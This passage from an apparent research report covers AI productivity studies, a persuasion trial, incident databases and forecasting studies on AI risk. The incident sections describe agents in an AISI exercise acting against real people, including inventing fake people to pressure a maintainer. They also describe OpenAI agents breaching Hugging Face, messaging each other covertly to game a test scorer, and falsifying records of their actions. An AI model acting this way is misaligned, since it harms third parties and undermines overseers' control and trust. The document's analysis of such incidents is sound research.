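Researchers can avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers by studying people at their ordinary work, but they then lose random assignment. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

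By April 2026, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests each month as in early 2025. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods found average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

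AI increased output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. METR's first trial used mature projects, so the two studies may conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

The extra code also needed checking. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code was worth.

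*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measured what happened after the code was written. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, it compared those who had adopted AI with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. An MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), reports that software releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They conclude that the human parts of the process limit the overall gain.

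This strongly supports the normal-technology view that faster work on one task need not change the final result much. The catastrophic-risk coalition can reply that companies may automate the other tasks too, as He and colleagues' company did with much of its reviewing. App downloads are also weak evidence about AI companies' own research.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the effect on such research. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and Kwa (2026) calculated from this that AI coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, which the studies of finished products call into question. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

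### A trial in which AI clearly won

Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other universities got a much clearer result when they tested persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

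Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral conversation. AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Coaching from the same AI did not close the gap. But AI did no better than the coached debaters when its messages were limited to human length and speed. Its advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can make, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

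In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. But a follow-up in September 2026 found that most of the effects had faded. Among people who answered again, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

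There is little direct evidence on whether rival coalitions accepted this result more readily than the biology trial. They have less reason to dispute the measurement, because the effect was large and the researchers published enough data to reproduce it. The result also matters to coalitions worried about present harms, who can connect it to fraud and political manipulation, and to those worried about catastrophe, who can connect it to AI systems that might mislead their overseers.

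Rival coalitions can then argue about what the result means outside the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a campaign's reach may matter more than how persuasive each message is. Conversations in the policy experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will spend that long discussing a proposal with a stranger without being paid. Someone with the normal-technology view could accept the experiments in full and still expect little effect on elections, while others might worry about people who talk to the same AI model every day.

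### Keeping results up to date

A trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. Participants in the biology trial received GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. In that time, the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks more than tripled. Progress in software may not carry over to laboratory work, but people who fear large uplift can reasonably object to relying on the old result.

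Righetti proposes running such trials every six months, or continuously, with new participants joining as companies release new models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he expects later ones to be quicker. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. AI companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. Between trials, companies would still use ordinary tests, and each trial would show how far to trust those tests.

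This proposal works best for models that a company can still restrict after release. If a trial reveals a danger six months later, the company can strengthen the safeguards on such a model, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Righetti therefore recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

A standing trial would also need a control group, and METR's experience suggests that people may become less willing to join one. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and others in which everyone receives the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that might deter enthusiastic users even more. A trial could instead give the control group an older model, which would show whether new models help more than old ones. That may be the more useful comparison once almost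 everyone uses AI.

Short experiments are easier to update with newer models. Hackenburg and colleagues' later studies included models that did not exist when the first study began. Laboratory skills take weeks to learn, so a biology trial can't be shortened as much.

### Trials that would be too dangerous to run

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out a complete project. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Most forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey thought that success in the trial would be strongly related to the ability to build an influenza virus, but testing this would be dangerous because participants would have to try to build one.

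The trial also provides little evidence about whether AI could help experts design new weapons. Righetti regards studies of this question as essential but much harder to run. Experts are scarce and differ more from one another than beginners do, so small random groups may be badly matched. Success is also harder to define for a new design than for an established procedure.

Publishing results can create risks, which an advisory board considered before it allowed Hong and colleagues to publish. AISI does not share most of the persuasion transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Researchers who found a large biological uplift would probably have to withhold more, so sceptics could not fully check their evidence, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

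## Records of AI incidents

Incident records describe failures that nobody planned, unlike tests and trials, which measure AI under conditions that researchers choose. One well-documented case can prove that a type of failure is possible, and an investigation may reveal its cause. But even thousands of cases can't show how likely the failure is unless someone also knows how often people used AI without that failure occurring.

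### Who collects the records

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and from its editors' searches of the news. Its definition of an incident is deliberately broad and includes, for example, a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person. According to the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, the editors add to their rules as new kinds of cases appear because experts have never agreed on what counts as AI.

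Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to Incident 1618. Atherton, one of the editors, sorted them into these themes:

| Theme | New records |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 25 |
| Invented citations and other errors in formal documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
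| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Other misuse of people's identity, privacy or reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public authorities, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates people's rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000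 news articles a day and uses OpenAI's language models to select the events that qualify. In mid-September 2026, the monitor contained about 17,629 incidents and hazards, almost 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database had recorded by July.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a third project, but they don't collect their own cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that takes 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker uses the database's records, finding the same pattern in both is not independent confirmation.

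Fraud is also common in the tracker. An earlier version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. About three-quarters of the malicious incidents were scams, fraud or targeted manipulation. Only 2% of incidents happened before a company had released the system, so the records contain little about accidents inside AI laboratories, which are a major concern for the catastrophic-risk coalition.

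### Why the totals mislead

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that incidents reported to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were reported in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But people also used AI much more in those years, and nobody has a reliable figure for total use. If use doubled in a year while reported incidents rose by 50%, reported incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter.

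The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A campaigner for regulation could accurately cite the rising total and an opponent the falling share, but neither figure measures the risk of using AI. The share would fall, for example, if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

Both collections also depend on what journalists notice. The OECD's *AI Incidents* says it starts from media reports because many other incidents never become public. A fake video of a politician is usually made for the public to see, but someone rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved. Discrimination is therefore probably more common relative to deepfakes than the records suggest. This gives the present-harms coalition a reason to distrust the totals, even though most entries concern present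 harms.

The editors' own searches also affect the counts. Atherton investigated Kosovo after seeing reports of manipulated media around an election there. As a result, a country of fewer than two million people accounts for 14 of the 25 new records of political manipulation. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Other new records describe much older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. The latest batch is about a third larger than the previous two, which contained 108 and 109 records, but incidents may not have risen by that much. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) adds that the database's totals for past years keep changing.

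Records from different years are harder to compare because the OECD adopted its current classification system in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries. Another problem is that its hazard category includes warnings. The monitor recorded a hazard when Anthropic's chief executive told CBS News in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. It also recorded two hazards on 12 September for what appears to be the same call by AI executives for slower development. The catastrophic-risk coalition could therefore raise the number of recorded hazards by issuing more warnings, and its opponents would have good reason to reject the total as evidence of danger.

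A simple total also gives every case the same weight. In the latest batch of the AI Incident Database, a scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy counts as one incident, as does the reported involvement of an AI targeting system in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school.

Ratings of severity could correct this if people agreed on them. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents for 10 types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Members of rival coalitions would probably agree less. The reviewers settled their differences through discussion, which suggests that rivals could at least find out why their ratings differ. But 10 incidents are too few to show how well this would work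 for a whole database.

### A count that includes the uneventful cases

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is one of the few incident reports that also count the runs without an incident. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions) took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

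The overall rate was 8%, but rates differed greatly between models. AISI's figures imply that the behaviour occurred in 9 of 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not occur in the other five models' 44 runs. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the number of runs in which the behaviour occurred is a better guide to how often it began.

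One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A standard margin of error, calculated from the number of runs, assumes that one run doesn't influence another, so it would make the 8% look more precise than it is.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The results show that the behaviour happened more than once, and that one model was much more prone to it than others under the same conditions, but the 8% doesn't estimate how often a customer's AI agent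 will attack someone. A rival who doubts that the results are relevant could ask AISI to repeat the exercise with the filters on and the instructions corrected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking ability.

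Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report from METR and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was under contract to METR for the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

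Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Both reports attribute the attack mainly to an internal research model, with a smaller role for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) puts Sol's share at roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

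The two accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI considers attempts to look up solutions online a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. But OpenAI also reports that many agents already had the correct answer and continued because they feared the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an answer was found, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores. Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test, and neither found that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face.

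Both also stress the role of impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI likewise suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, although some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to succeed legitimately. Developers could test this explanation by giving the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of a task and comparing its behavior.

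Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that described the activity on the message board as "clearly unethical". Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, though Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because both rely on data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigators' work. OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. The agreement between the reports did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked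 or how training had produced the behaviour.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They did not catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also knew that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, although they stood by their conclusions. The main facts are well supported, since Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion and OpenAI had little reason to falsely claim responsibility. A sceptic has more reason to question the account of what the agents were trying to do.

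### Different explanations for the same attack

Cotra thought the incident showed how close AI might be to escaping human control. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes her as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. She noted that these agents had not tried hard to hide, and feared that a later group might hide its actions so well that people would get no warning this clear. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and listed four patterns of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

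People at Hugging Face sounded calmer. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes the chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Cotra could agree with both of them, because a system that ignores limits in pursuit of a trivial goal can be dangerous without malice. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this type of conduct at AISI "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

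Others looked for human mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The company was also not running its usual monitoring on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

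The agents had also used a service run by Modal, a cloud computing company. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had left the service open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Willison files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks".

Poor security and misaligned behaviour can both help explain the attack. It would not have happened without the agents' persistence, and OpenAI might have stopped it with better monitoring. People disagree mainly about which cause matters more for the future, and one of OpenAI's findings can support either answer. In a test designed after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

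Someone with the normal-technology view could take this as evidence that ordinary engineering works. The acceleration coalition could add that OpenAI should repair its security and carry on. The catastrophic-risk coalition could reply that companies often test new models without those protections, and that a hundredfold reduction is not enough when tens of thousands of agents are running and one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others. The present-harms coalition could call the case corporate negligence and argue that a company that let its product break into another company's systems should be liable for the damage. The Record also expected questions about liability and disclosure.

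The clearest changes of view came from the organisations whose own tests had gone wrong. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider. Its staff must now justify such access each time. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a training run or evaluation. Both organisations changed secondary beliefs about how to test AI safely without having to abandon a basic commitment, since both already accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous.

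The executives' statements in September may reflect a deeper change. According to the OECD monitor, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in calling for slower development. Their position on the pace of the whole industry is much closer to a policy core belief than a position on internet access rules would be. However, the Hugging Face attack was only one of several events that summer, and chief executives may have commercial or political reasons to support a slowdown. A few months is also too short a time to show that a change of belief will last.

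Agreement about remedies was similarly limited. Better monitoring and stronger isolation are hard to oppose, because they would help whether the main problem was the models or the company's security. A pause in development makes sense mainly to people who think better security will not be enough.

### What companies must report

Aviation's mature reporting system distinguishes an accident, which causes loss of life or substantial damage, from an incident, which makes an accident much more likely. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. The AI Incident Database reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes part of the decline to the systematic study of past cases.

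AI lacks two of aviation's advantages. Aviation analysts know how far passengers have flown, so they can calculate a death rate. And American accident investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, while Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI's invitation. Before their report appeared, METR had urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

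Three laws make some reporting compulsory:

| Law | What companies must report | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities for high-risk systems, usually within 15 days; the EU's AI Office for the most powerful general-purpose models, without undue delay | The law does not generally require publication |
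| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual reports from that office |

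California's duty took effect in January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. The EU's duty already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's duty depends on rules that have been postponed until at least December 2027.

These reports will be of only limited use to rival coalitions. Regulators may learn a lot from them, but a researcher who distrusts the regulator can't check a confidential file, and an anonymised summary may omit the details needed to decide what caused an incident. None of the three laws requires companies to report how many times their systems ran without trouble, so the official totals will have the same weakness as the databases.

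Whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify in California is also debatable. Most of the law's categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe on a much larger scale. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to falsify their records, and the test measured hacking, not deception, but they were mainly trying to fool a scorer. People who disagree about catastrophic risk will also disagree about whether the attack showed a materially greater risk, so a coalition's beliefs can influence what enters the official record.

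### A record that two coalitions could share

The present-harms and catastrophic-risk coalitions both have reasons to want compulsory reporting, but they would count different things. Campaigners against biased policing want to know how many people the police have wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, while people worried about catastrophe want to know about agents that evade their developers' controls, even if nobody was hurt. A combined total would be useful to neither coalition.

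The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards suggests a better arrangement, in which a shared record lists actual harm separately from near misses, as aviation does, and excludes mere warnings. The EU's definition of a serious incident already covers both violations of fundamental rights and disruption of critical infrastructure, so both coalitions could find relevant cases in the same system. California's definition would give the present-harms coalition far fewer relevant cases, because it omits discrimination and most fraud.

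The coalitions could also press for the same improvements. Both need companies and public bodies to disclose cases that journalists would miss, and both need figures for total use, such as the number of facial recognition searches or the hours that agents have run. They could support these demands for different reasons, as in the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommend.

The coalitions would need more than a common database to learn from each other. A well-documented near miss might persuade a civil rights campaigner that loss of control is a practical problem, while a long list of wrongful arrests might persuade someone focused on catastrophe that existing regulators are too weak to handle anything worse. But no number of wrongful arrests can show whether a catastrophe is likely, and the fact that none has happened yet is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the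 chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would be a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one. Past years are an even poorer guide if each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not.

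## Studies of whether evidence moves people who disagree about AI risk

Few studies have brought together people who disagree about AI risk and recorded whether they changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two. The first, a tournament held from June to October 2022, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post co-written by Rose Hadshar. Participants forecast threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

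Critics suggested that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, or that too few of the experts could make a good case for worrying about AI. The institute designed a second study partly to test these explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute released in March 2024, and in a shorter paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2025.

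### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the study, and its staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group.

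Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on an online forum and held a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks, usually with a moderator. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might settle the argument. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

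| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a reason closer to the subject of the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, so the sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell.

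The study gave the sceptics more exposure to the other side's case than it gave the concerned group. The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. If unfamiliarity with the arguments had been the main obstacle to agreement, the sceptics should have changed their views more than the concerned group did.

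Misunderstanding does not explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were similar to those the other group gave for itself. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

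### How to measure what a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues next examined whether the groups disagreed about the risk because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about 10 minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it did not happen. They could do this because a consistent person's present forecast is the average of the two possible later ones:

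p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Here p is the present forecast of catastrophe, q is the chance of the event, p₁ is the forecast if the event happens and p₀ is the forecast if it doesn't. For example, a person might put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, give the event a 35% chance and expect to raise their forecast to 28% if it happens. They must then be willing to lower their forecast to 15.7% if it doesn't.

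The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast is enough to bring the average to 0.1%. If they think the chance is greater than that, their current forecast should be higher.

The institute's first measure, value of information, is the amount that a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores high if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. The following formula reproduces the institute's published examples:

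value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

H measures uncertainty, which is greatest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. With base-10 logarithms, the person in the example starts with an uncertainty of 0.217 and expects it to be about 0.213 after learning the answer. The question is therefore worth about 0.0045, or 2% of what the person would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. The concerned group's better questions were worth about as much to them.

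The second measure, value of discrimination, is positive if two people expect to disagree less once they know the answer and negative if they expect to disagree more. Both measures use logarithms, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a change from 15% to 18%. The Forecasting Research Institute has published its code and the participants' conditional forecasts in *adversarial-collab*, so people who dislike the ranking can try another scale.

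### The question that mattered to both groups

The strongest shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and "successfully evade being deactivated" outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other. The next-best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

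The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Blake thought METR had a 15% chance of reaching this conclusion, and Yael thought it had a 31.5% chance. If METR did reach it, Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap between them would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If METR did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

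Since both thought the second outcome more likely, they could expect to end up slightly closer. The institute calculates that the gap would shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Averaging the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. The institute's figure is higher apparently because it measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied the percentage to the gap. For another pair, the same question was expected to remove 23% of the disagreement, so individual pairs can differ a lot from the typical figure.

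The table compares this question with some others. Before considering any of the questions, the median sceptic put the risk at about 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
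| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |

The sceptics found theoretical arguments for AI risk unconvincing but were willing to respond to a demonstration. A model that could copy itself and avoid being switched off would show them that something they considered very unlikely was possible. The concerned group expected such abilities to appear, so several more years of progress without them would be mildly reassuring. Both groups could therefore learn something from a capability evaluation, although they would learn different things.

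Ordinary measures of progress lacked this connection to the dispute. More than half of each group did not consider faster economic growth relevant to AI risk, and many participants pointed out that 4% growth would not be unusual, since the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would solve new mathematics problems, yet such a solution would hardly have changed their estimate of the risk. Many of their doubts were about whether AI would want to harm people, whether it could kill everyone and how society would respond, and a mathematics score would provide little evidence about any of these.

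A question about much faster growth had the opposite problem. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The concerned group found this question the most valuable. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others saw it only as a sign that such AI existed. Even a perfect measurement of growth could leave this disagreement about theory unresolved.

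Even the METR question had some of this ambiguity. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be good news, because evaluators would have detected the danger in time for governments to act. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. One sceptic, James, objected that a model might have the three abilities "only barely" and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

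Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about AI safety researchers said that a change of mind by those researchers would not affect their own forecasts. Participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, and didn't mean that they would simply copy them. This supports Weible's view that tractability depends on the experts, and it suggests that more people will accept a finding if a respected sceptic helped to produce it.

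### Why the same evidence can widen a gap

Yael and Blake could disagree more after a result they both accepted, even if they interpreted it in exactly the same way.

Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%. They agree that a certain test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, both should multiply their odds by ten if they see that result. The first person's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%. The second person's rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. A reassuring result of the same strength would divide the odds by ten.

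| | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| After an alarming result | 77% | 1% | 76 |
| After a reassuring result | 3.2% | 0.01% | 3.2 |

Both people respond to the evidence, and by the same factor, so the first person's odds are 333 times the second's in every row. If a survey recorded only the gap in percentage points, the alarming result would appear to have increased their disagreement and the reassuring one to have reduced it.

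More evidence would eventually bring their estimates close together. After three independent results, each as alarming as the first, the second person would be at about 50% and the first at 99.7%. After six, both would be above 99%. If AI were heading for catastrophe, agreement might therefore come only after a long series of warnings, and the gap would grow before it shrank.

The median sceptic in the study said that the METR finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median forecast would stay at 25%, partly because its members disagreed about what the finding would mean. The sceptics were therefore more willing to learn from this evidence than the small expected change in the gap suggests, but they thought the evidence was very unlikely to appear.

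### What the near-term questions left unexplained

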